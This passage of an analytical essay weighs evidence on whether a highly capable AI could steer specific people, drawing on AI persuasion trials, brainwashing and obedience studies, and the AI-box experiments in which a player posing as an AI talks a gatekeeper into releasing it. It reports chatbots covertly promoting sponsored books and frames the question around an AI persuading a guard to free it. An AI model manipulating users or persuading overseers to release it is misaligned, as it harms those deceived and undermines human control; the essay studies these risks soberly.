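Results from formal debates are similar. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model took part in Oxford-style debates against human experts, with five raters judging each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it above the humans for clarity and confidence, but about the same for convincingness and quality of evidence. Debates usually limit how much each side can say, which would again prevent an AI from winning by saying more.

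It is less certain that conversation itself adds anything. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), participants moved 41% further after a conversation with GPT-4o than after reading a 200-word message it had written, and 52% further with the larger GPT-4.5. I would give the second study more weight because it had 76,977 participants in all. However, a conversation also contains more words than a single message, so the gain need not come from adapting to the person's replies.

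### Switching votes

Opinions about a candidate in a contested election should be harder to change than opinions about pension rules. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, using chatbots that argued for one of the leading candidates. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

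In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) gives 1.51 points for the chatbot supporting Donald Trump, while Polskie Radio, citing Czarnek, gives 2.3, so the two accounts may use different measures. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. American voters may have shifted less because they had already heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot could tell them little that was new.

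David Rand, a senior author of the research, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Vanguard, that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed their answer after the conversation when asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, about one in 25 did.

These figures appear to be success rates, but their meaning depends on who was counted. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that among Americans who had said they would not vote for Trump, one in 35 said they would after talking to the chatbot that supported him. Among those who had said they would not vote for Harris, one in 21 switched after talking to hers. Those two rates average about one in 26, so Rand's "one in 25" probably describes people who had not planned to vote for the candidate, not all voters. AFP's report doesn't say whether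 he had subtracted the people who would have changed their answer after a neutral conversation. If he had not, the chatbots' own success rates were lower.

Taken at face value, the chatbots failed about 900,000 times per million attempts in Canada and Poland and 960,000 times in the United States, while the six sigma standard allows 3.4. An agent with no influence would fail every time, so on this scale the chatbots were much closer to having no effect than to having control.

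This comparison is irrelevant to an election, because a campaign that could switch one in 25 opposing voters would win many close races. But a switched answer is only a stated voting intention, which, as Rand told AFP, is not the same as an actual vote.

### How long the effect lasts

An agent gains little by changing a person's answer if the answer changes back before the person acts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36–42% of the effect remained. Rand told AFP that about half remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Few social science studies find any effect that lasts a month, so researchers were surprised that this much remained.

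The trial against expert persuaders had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their views again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. They had not preregistered the follow-up, but the results didn't seem to depend on who chose to reply.

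Opinions seem to revert quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but roughly 14% of the AI's effect remained. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies and the ten-month estimate is imprecise.

Repeated conversations might offset the decay. Suppose each conversation moves a person's opinion by 13 points and 40% of the total shift remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the total shift would level off at about 22 points just after each conversation and about 9 points just before the next. That assumes the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is generous, since the AI would have used its best arguments early on. More frequent conversations might do better, or people might grow tired of them.

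### Whether persuasiveness has a ceiling

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* also provides the best evidence on what makes an AI persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, varying the models' size, training, instructions and information about the participant.

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were small. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added 1.59 points. The trend line is straight on a logarithmic scale, so it shows no ceiling, but another 10 points would take about two million times as much computation. Among models that their developers had trained further with undisclosed methods, the gain was just 0.32 points per tenfold increase and could well have been zero.

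Training after the initial stage mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, level with a far larger model, a version of GPT-4o.

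This method is a modest version of the search that Yudkowsky fears, in which a model of people guides the choice of what to say. It helped much less with models that were already good at conversation, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The first gains from this method are small, but a test with 12 drafts doesn't show its limit, because a superintelligence could write thousands of very different drafts and predict reactions far better.

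The instructions given to a model made a moderate difference. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values were less persuasive. In the election trials, too, the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

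Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one. This counts against the idea that an AI could control people by knowing them intimately, but the models had very little information about each participant: an initial rating, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant with access to a year of someone's messages would have much more, and nobody has measured how much that would help.

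The amount of information people can read may limit persuasion in a way these curves don't show directly. In the trial against expert persuaders, the unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the restricted one and gained 4.2 points. If each doubling of the number of claims added the same number of points, another 10 points would take about 540 claims in one conversation. At the same number of words per claim, that would be more than 25,000 words, or nearly two hours of reading, compared with the roughly 1,800 words participants received. Few people would try to read that much, and they couldn't do it in a quarter of an hour.

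So an AI that persuades mainly by making more claims will exhaust the reader's patience fairly soon. This limit doesn't apply to all persuasion. An agent might instead find better claims, build trust over months, or offer something other than information. These trials did not measure the effects of those methods, so we can't use the curves to estimate how far they would move people.

### From opinions to actions

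An agent that needs someone to act cares little about what that person believes. To test whether conversations also change what people do, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked British participants to sign real petitions on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to another site, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The two experiments had 14,779 participants.

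In one experiment, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. In the other, the increase was 19.7 points, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. The most successful set of instructions, which let the AI choose among all the techniques the researchers were testing, added 23.7 points, or about one extra signature for every four conversations.

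The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight methods for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign. Helping them plan when and how they would act got more signatures. The correlation between a method's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing was only 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight sets of instructions in the second.

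The researchers describe the two effects as uncorrelated, but with so few conditions the true correlations could be quite different from zero. The usual approximation gives a range of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The correlations also compare methods, not people, so someone who changes their mind could still be more likely to sign. They do show that it would be unwise to use a ranking of AIs by opinion change to predict which will best control behaviour.

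The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. So it mostly got people to act on support they already had. To make people act against their own inclinations, an agent would need to influence those who don't already agree, and the effect on behaviour was weaker in that group.

The gap between AI and human persuaders was wider for charitable giving. In the last experiment of the trial against experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

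Much of the difference came from the size of the gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Typing may also have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, if their experience came mainly from speaking to people. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same participants a new bonus and could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations.

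### Choosing a sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to steering in the strict sense. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from an imitation bookshop with a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five leading language models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways.

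The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the models could not succeed just by guessing what people would have bought anyway. A shop with no influence would have sold a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column, detection, shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted really were sponsored, averaged across participants. People who noticed nothing count as zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
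|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books at the top barely changed how often people chose them, but when the chatbot was told to promote them, people chose them nearly three times as often as on the search page. If 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book anyway, the chatbot redirected about half of the rest. Labels and a warning made only a small difference, which could have been due to chance. Hiding the attempt to persuade made it harder to spot, but also made the chatbot succeed about a third less often.

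The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but how they described the alternatives better predicted success. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. They were also more likely to choose it when the chatbot matched it to their stated tastes. Salvi and colleagues caution that the chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. Still, the pattern suggests that someone who controls how options are presented has less need to argue for one, as in the Vancouver card force, where people could name any card but saw only one clearly.

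Even so, the chatbot told to persuade failed 38.8% of the time, about 114,000 times the six sigma failure rate. It also had an easy target, since any sponsored book counted as a success. Each search of the catalogue returned one sponsored book among five, so a long conversation could turn up several.

The choice also mattered little to most participants. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, only 30–39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbots produced real conviction, because people kept a book they had been steered to about as often as one they had found themselves. I think the evidence is weaker than that, since most people in every group took the dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups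 that had used a persuasive chatbot.

### What no trial has tested

All these trials measured how a group of willing, paid volunteers responded to a brief conversation. None picked a specific person in advance and counted how often an AI could bring that person to a randomly chosen outcome. The trials could therefore show that a chatbot persuades about half of a group, but not whether a different approach could have persuaded any of the others.

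The requests were also small. Participants risked a pound, an email address or the choice of a book, and nobody asked them to give up a job, break the law or betray a friend. The most resistance they had was an opposing political opinion, which a person can revise on a slider without consequences. Even petitions worked best on people who already agreed with them, so we can't assume the same success rates for a guard who would lose his job for opening the door.

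A stronger agent could also have advantages that these experiments did not test. The participants exchanged text with a stranger for a matter of minutes. The AI had no money to offer, no voice or face, no control over the participant's surroundings, and no history with the person. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain or compound its effects. A trial in which an assistant had a year to move one person towards an act that required sacrifice would test the claim of control much more directly, but an ethics committee would probably not approve it. The evidence on long contact and extreme demands comes instead from people who attempted such control without asking for approval, or before the rules became strict.

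## Attempts at near-total control of individuals

A prison camp gives a persuader most of what the chatbot trials lacked: months of contact, control over food and sleep, and a target who can't leave. During the Korean War of 1950–53, Chinese and North Korean captors had this power over thousands of American soldiers. Reports that they had "brainwashed" some of them led many people in the West to believe that communist states had found an irresistible way to control minds.

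### Prisoners in Korea and China

At the end of the Korean War, prisoners could choose whether to go home. The website Korean War Educator counts 7,140 captured Americans, of whom 4,418 returned and 21 refused, or about 0.5% of those who lived to choose. Conditions in the camps were terrible, and American military sources cited in PBS's *North Korea and the Korean War* (2004) put deaths in captivity at roughly 38%.

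The captors got one prisoner in 200 to refuse to go home, but they got some cooperation from most. Schein, a psychologist who had interviewed returning prisoners, separates collaboration from conversion in *Brainwashing*. He traced most collaboration to the need to survive, not to any acceptance of communism. The blog Global Dashboard quotes his finding that only a few men avoided collaborating altogether, while most did things that seemed trivial to them but were useful to the Chinese. A man might admit that America had faults, then sign a list of them, then read it out to a discussion group or on the radio.

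The 0.5% also doesn't measure what a determined effort could have achieved. Qu's *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War* describes how Chinese officials expected the American prisoners to be deceived fellow workers, but many rallied around the Ku Klux Klan to resist them. By mid-1951 the Chinese had largely given up on converting the Americans and concentrated on keeping them under control.

Prisoners on the other side refused to go home far more often. *Other prisoners*, a page on the Australian government's Anzac Portal, puts the total at about 22,600. About 14,000 of the roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan instead of returning to China. American indoctrination can't be credited with all of these refusals, because many of the men had fought for the Chinese Nationalists before the communists absorbed their units. Anti-communist prisoners also ran some of the compounds, and beat or forcibly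 tattooed men who wanted to return. *Introduction for The Hijacked War*, from a history of these prisoners, mentions 440 men whom the camps had listed as refusing but who later sought to go back, 70 of them in the final two days.

The Chinese used a more intensive method, "thought reform", on Western civilians imprisoned in China. Schein divides it into two phases. In the first, which he calls unfreezing, the prison broke down the prisoner's strength and his picture of himself. Guards cut off his mail, interrupted his sleep and identified him by a number. His cellmates, who were further along in their own reform, denounced him day and night for failing to confess. He could not satisfy them by inventing a crime, because they wanted him to see his actual past as criminal.

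In the second phase, changing, the prisoner came to identify with one or more cellmates and to judge himself by their standards. By those standards, a letter describing a trip through farmland counted as economic intelligence for the enemy. Once he began to confess to such things, his cellmates befriended him, ending weeks or months of isolation.

Some prisoners' beliefs changed substantially and lastingly, but almost all the successes with Westerners came from one prison in Peking. Schein attributes that prison's results partly to its more skilled and motivated staff. How long a change lasted depended partly on whether people back home supported it. Schein overstates the case when he calls the unanimous view of several other people "virtually impossible to resist psychologically", because in his main evidence, Asch's work on conformity, about a quarter of participants never gave in to a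 unanimous group.

### MKUltra

The fear of brainwashing helped prompt the CIA to search for ways to control behaviour. Its MKUltra programme, which began in 1953, paid for research on drugs, hypnosis and other methods. In 1977 the Senate Intelligence Committee heard evidence about safe houses with two-way mirrors and LSD tests on people who did not know they were taking the drug.

John Gittinger, a psychologist who had spent 26 years at the agency, told the hearing that by the early 1960s the agency had concluded that brainwashing involved no secret technique. It was largely a matter of isolating someone and keeping them under prolonged stress and interrogation. Sidney Gottlieb, who ran the programme, judged the drugs and techniques too unpredictable in their effects on individuals to be useful in operations, according to a memo quoted by the journalist John Marks in *The Search for the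 "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979).

Nobody can calculate a success rate for MKUltra, because the CIA's director ordered its files destroyed in 1973. According to *Project MKUltra*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, investigators had to rely on testimony and the papers that survived. The agency would in any case have learned little from secretly drugging people without a comparison group. But it had money, secrecy and few scruples, and would have had good reason to keep a method that worked, so its decision to end the programme in the 1960s is fairly good evidence that it had not found one.

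### Joining and leaving the Unification Church

In the 1970s the public began to suspect new religious movements of brainwashing, above all the Unification Church of the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon. Some parents thought the church's methods were almost irresistible and its effects almost permanent, so they paid to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed".

In surveys listed by the British religion database BRIN, Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the church's members and people who applied to attend its workshops. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that 90% of workshop attendees did not join and that most of those who did join left within two years. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) gives the share of attendees who were full-time members two years later as 4%. That figure covers only people interested enough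 to attend, so the rate among everyone whom members approached in the street must have been far lower.

*Psychological induction into the large-group* reports on an American study that followed people through a church's 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days, 71% left, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined believed the church's teaching no more strongly than those who left late in the series, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker ties to people outside it. This suggests that the workshops partly selected people who were free to join, though the study was observational and can't show that weak ties caused people to join.

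Defenders of the idea of mind control reply that none of them claimed it works on everyone, and that 4% is a remarkable rate for getting people to give up their jobs and become full-time missionaries after a short workshop. By comparison, about 1% of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and then went home to their families. This is a good defence of the claim that the church was unusually influential, but in making it the defenders concede that the church could not control a person of its choosing.

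An observer who met only current members could easily conclude that the Unification Church had near-total control over people, because those it had failed to control had left. In *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) recalls asking 425 members when they had first accepted that Moon was the Messiah. Three said they were still not certain, a few did not answer, and none said that he was not the Messiah. Members let Moon decide where they lived, what work they did and whom they married, although some turned down the spouse he proposed.

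The same problem affects the most notorious case, Jonestown. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at this settlement in Guyana, most from cyanide. Barker points out that some of them may not have been willing. Nearly 300 were under 17, adults squirted poison into babies' mouths, and several people died of gunshot wounds while trying to escape. Many adults do seem to have killed themselves on Jones's orders, which shows how far such control can go with some people. But the number of deaths doesn't give a success rate, because it includes murders and leaves out everyone who had left Jones earlier.

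### Obedience to an experimenter

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s measured the effects of strong pressure much better. A volunteer, the "teacher", was told to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer in a memory test, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time. The "learner" was an actor who received no shocks, but in most versions the teacher could hear him protest, scream and finally fall silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter responded with up to four set phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

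In the first published version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 men continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Psychiatrists he consulted had expected about one person in a thousand to do so. Milgram then varied the situation.

| Situation | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant helped | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Learner in the next room | 26 of 40 (65%) |
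| Shabby office with no visible link to Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter gave orders by telephone | about 21% |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 0 of 20 |

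Milgram's experimenter needed no special charm or knowledge of the individual to get most people to do something that visibly distressed them. But small changes in the situation, such as a colleague's refusal, removed most of his influence. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants obeyed to the end.

Milgram's experimenter could probably get participants to stop more easily than he could get them to continue. In another version of the experiment, he told them to stop while the learner insisted on continuing, and all 20 participants stopped. If a coin flip had decided whether he had to get people to continue or to stop, he would have succeeded with about 65% of people in the first case and nearly all in the second, or roughly 82% overall. An agent with no influence would have succeeded 50% of the time.

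Later researchers have had to use milder versions of the experiment. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out, and 28 of 40 people were ready to go on. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 people pressed all ten switches of a shortened series. About a fifth of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts stopped later, so these figures are not directly comparable with his 65%. If the same share had stopped in Burger's study, about 55% of his participants would have reached 450 volts.

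The psychologist Gina Perry listened to Milgram's recordings and found that the experimenter often departed from his script and argued with people who wanted to stop. This is a flaw in a test of obedience to standard orders, but it makes the experiments more relevant to the question of control, because a steering agent would also adapt to its target.

The other objection is that many participants doubted that the shocks were real. In Milgram's follow-up, only 56% said they fully believed the learner was in pain, and a reanalysis by Perry and colleagues (2020) found that these believers were more likely to disobey. The true obedience rate among people who know they are hurting someone may therefore be well below 65%. However, Charles Sheridan and Richard King (1972) had 26 students give real shocks to a puppy, and 20 went to the highest level. All 13 women did so, but 13 successes are too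 few to rule out a 20% failure rate.

An experiment in hospitals came closer to the case of the night guard. Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) had a stranger telephone 22 nurses on duty, claim to be a doctor, and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Hospital rules forbade such telephone orders, but 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse.

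This is a striking success rate for one phone call to a particular person at work, but the failure rate is still about 13,000 times what six sigma allows. Success also fell sharply when Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) repeated the test with a familiar drug and let nurses talk to their colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose.

### Hypnosis

Hypnotists can make people feel that an arm is rising by itself, and can reduce pain in some patients. But people differ greatly in how they respond. Roughly 10–15% respond to most suggestions on standard tests, and a similar share respond to almost none. These differences are stable over decades. Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989) retested people after 25 years and found a correlation of 0.71 with their original scores. A hypnotist whose chosen target responds poorly therefore can't expect to succeed by trying again.

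Early experiments seemed to show that hypnotised people would do dangerous or harmful things. Martin Orne and Frederick Evans (1965) repeated one with a comparison group. They told participants to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare hands, and throw the acid at an assistant. Hidden precautions kept everyone safe. Five of six deeply hypnotised people did all three, but so did all six people who were only pretending to be hypnotised.

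Participants later explained that they had trusted the experimenters not to let anyone come to harm. The obvious interpretation is that people complied because they were taking part in an experiment, and that hypnosis added little or nothing. Groups of six are too small to exclude a modest effect, and no ethics committee would allow a test with a real crime. But the research does not support the idea that a hypnotist can override a person's settled refusal, and the pretenders' behavior shows that ordinary trust can explain a frightening act that looks like proof of mind control.

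### The AI-box experiments

Few people have tried to steer someone to one fixed outcome using only conversation when that person had promised to resist. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried this in 2002, after people told him that a dangerous AI could simply be kept in a "box", a computer with no connection except a text screen. He played the AI, and another person played the gatekeeper who decides whether to let it out.

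The players typed to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could drop out of character and could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer real money or favours in return for release. The gatekeeper had to let the AI out by choice, so tricking them into typing the wrong words did not count as a win.

Yudkowsky won his first two games, which had small stakes. People then offered to bet thousands of dollars that he could not persuade them. He played three of these people, beating the first and losing to the other two. He then stopped, and later explained that he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

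Three wins in five is a 60% success rate, but with so few games the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were also far from a random sample, since they came from circles that discuss AI risk and had chosen to spend hours on the game. In 2013 a LessWrong user called Tuxedage reported losing one game and later winning two, again among people interested in the subject.

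Both men kept their conversations secret. Yudkowsky feared that readers who saw the argument that had worked would decide it would not have worked on them, and learn nothing. He insisted that he had used no special trick. But without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether he found a weakness in the gatekeepers' reasoning, wore them down emotionally, or convinced them that a win would make other people take AI risk more seriously. That last argument would apply only to the game, because a real gatekeeper would have no such reason to give in.

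If the reports are honest, some people who feel sure they could refuse for two hours are wrong, which is a reason not to rely on a gatekeeper's confidence. The games are much weaker evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would give in, because the players who released the AI lost at most some money and put nobody in danger. Yudkowsky's two losses also don't show what a superintelligence would fail to do, because he was a human playing one.

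### Willing followers and combined skill

Sceptics about superhuman persuasion argue from such cases that charismatic leaders and hypnotists succeed with people who are already willing, in favourable circumstances, and rarely repeat that success elsewhere.

The claim about circumstances has strong support. Milgram's success rate ranged from 0 to 92.5% while the experimenter's basic task stayed the same, and the nurses' compliance fell from 95% to 11% when the drug was familiar and they could ask a colleague. The workshop figures fit the claim about willing people. So does sociologist Bryan Wilson's remark, quoted by Barker, that charisma describes a relationship more than a personal quality. Followers have to grant a leader authority and can withdraw it.

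But the claim about willing people does not fit all the evidence. Most of Milgram's participants did not want to hurt the learner, and nearly all the nurses and students whom Hofling questioned expected to refuse. These people were willing to cooperate with a scientist or a doctor, and that willingness led them to do something they would have rejected if someone had proposed it openly.

The claim that success rarely repeats is also too strong. Researchers in many countries have reproduced high obedience with ordinary experimenters, so the experimental setup works repeatedly without anyone especially gifted at gaining obedience. Moon won followers in Korea, Japan and the West, although Barker thinks Western membership probably never exceeded a few thousand in the 1970s and 1980s. A leader who rose to power only once may have had no reason to try again elsewhere.

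The usual reply to the sceptics is that an agent with the skills of many different persuaders would reach most people. The group cell in Schein's account worked partly in this way, because having several cellmates made it more likely that at least one would be enough like the prisoner for him to identify with, and that at least one would see through whatever defence he tried. An AI could play all these characters. The better results at the Peking prison also suggest that skill at persuasion matters.

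How much an agent would gain by combining different persuaders' skills depends on how often those persuaders succeed with the same people. Suppose each of many movements could keep 4% of the people who attended its workshops. If a person's susceptibility to each movement were independent, 17 movements would together keep half of all attenders, and 309 would keep all but at most 3.4 per million. If every movement attracted the same people, such as those with few outside ties, 309 movements would keep no more people than one. The stability of hypnotic response and the weaker ties of those who joined the church both suggest some overlap, but nobody has tested the same people with many different persuaders.

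The reply also combines successes at different tasks. A preacher converts someone, a hypnotist makes an arm rise, and a man in a grey lab coat gets someone to press a switch. If each succeeds with a different third of the population, everyone is open to some kind of influence, but the people the preacher converts may still refuse to press the switch. An agent that needs a particular guard to open a door can use only the skills that would get that guard to open it.

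## What limits influence outside the laboratory

Every political campaign and intelligence service can now rent language models of the kind that moved opinions further than champion debaters did in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. In late 2026, three writers looked for comparable influence outside the laboratory and found little. Felix Simon (2026) argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is much easier than winning people's attention and shifting their settled views. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) guessed that AI still ranked between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and swaying whole groups. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) concluded in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that success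 in studies had not carried over to real life.

### The campaigns of 2026

Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. A voter interviewed for NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) remembered only that the advertisements he saw had seemed clearly fake.

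Tadepalli adds that a late swing caused by the advertisements should have favoured Republicans, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence that the advertisements failed, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A video also can't respond to the viewer, so its failure is little evidence of how well conversation can persuade.

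Campaign text messages are a better comparison. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. More than 3 million of their messages led to just over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

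In the American election trial, about one in 25 people changed their stated vote after talking to a chatbot. If that rate held for everyone who replied to the campaign's texts, targeting 100,000 voters would switch 68 votes, compared with 4,000 among 100,000 trial participants, all of whom talk to the chatbot.

Foreign influence operations have done badly too. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation's material spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report dates from 2024, when the models were much weaker.

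Human persuaders also achieve little in elections. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in American general elections at zero. The poor results of 2026 therefore suggest that AI has not overcome the obstacles that professional campaigners also face, but they don't show that AI is worse than those campaigners.

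### Influence that nobody would notice

Some influence might escape this kind of search. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that chatbot conversations are private and that nobody audits them, whereas journalists can see a dishonest billboard. Gradual influence would be even harder to detect. If chatbots moved the vote by one percentage point over a year, the change would fall within a four-point polling error but could decide a close race.

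This argument is a good reply to the claim that AI has no influence, but it isn't evidence that the influence exists, and it becomes less plausible as the supposed effect gets larger. Elections are also poor evidence about whether an agent can control individuals, because controlling one particular official would leave no trace in the polls. For that question, it is more useful to ask which obstacles protect a particular person and what would remove them.

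### Getting a person's attention

Researchers pay trial participants to give the persuader their attention. Tadepalli notes that a canvasser first has to get people to listen. This costs money even when the persuader works for almost nothing. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

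Sending people more messages does little to make up for a lack of attention. Simon and Altay describe an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, roughly three a day, with minimal effect.

The obstacle disappears if the target starts the conversation. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT instead of discussing it with a friend or relative. About half of American adults now use chatbots. To reach the guard this way, an agent would have to run the particular assistant he already uses and keep it useful enough that he continues to use it.

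### Open vigilance

People also filter what they hear. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier calls this filtering "open vigilance" because it lets people accept useful messages as well as reject harmful ones. They compare a message with what they already believe. If the two conflict, a good argument can still persuade them, and so can a speaker who seems well informed and shares their interests. For example, a guard will look for smoke if a stranger tells him the building is on fire, but he may not bother if the fire officer tells him.

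Mercier bases this account on an evolutionary argument. Suppose a listener gains 1 unit by following honest advice and loses 5 by following a deceptive message. Believing everything is then better than believing nothing only if fewer than one message in six is deceptive. For a listener who accepts every honest message but rejects nine in ten deceptive ones, that threshold rises to two in three. Natural selection should therefore favour selective listeners over people whom a stranger could easily talk into a harmful act.

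Mercier argues that people whose judgement is impaired fall back on what they already believe and reject more of what they hear. If so, exhausting or distracting a target can make them harder to persuade. This fits the record of the Korean War prison camps, where captors got far more outward cooperation than real conversion.

People are also more careful when acting on a belief would involve risk or sacrifice. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding abused children. Mercier observes that most people who claimed to believe it did not act as if children were in danger. One man went there with a rifle, while others left bad reviews. An agent that gets someone to profess a belief may therefore still be far from getting them to act on it.

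Simon and Altay add evidence that people err towards disbelief. Across 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Repetition didn't reliably overcome distrust. Repeatedly hearing Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

Vigilance can still fail. Reed warblers have evolved alongside cuckoos and reject many of their eggs, yet they still feed cuckoo chicks that look nothing like their own. Natural selection also acts only against weaknesses that harmed our ancestors, so it would not have acted against one that only an agent far more capable than any human could exploit.

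This objection considerably weakens the evolutionary argument as applied to superintelligence. It shows that undiscovered weaknesses could exist, but not that everyone has one or that an agent could use one to produce any act it chose. Even weak vigilance would prevent six sigma control, because it only has to stop four attempts in a million.

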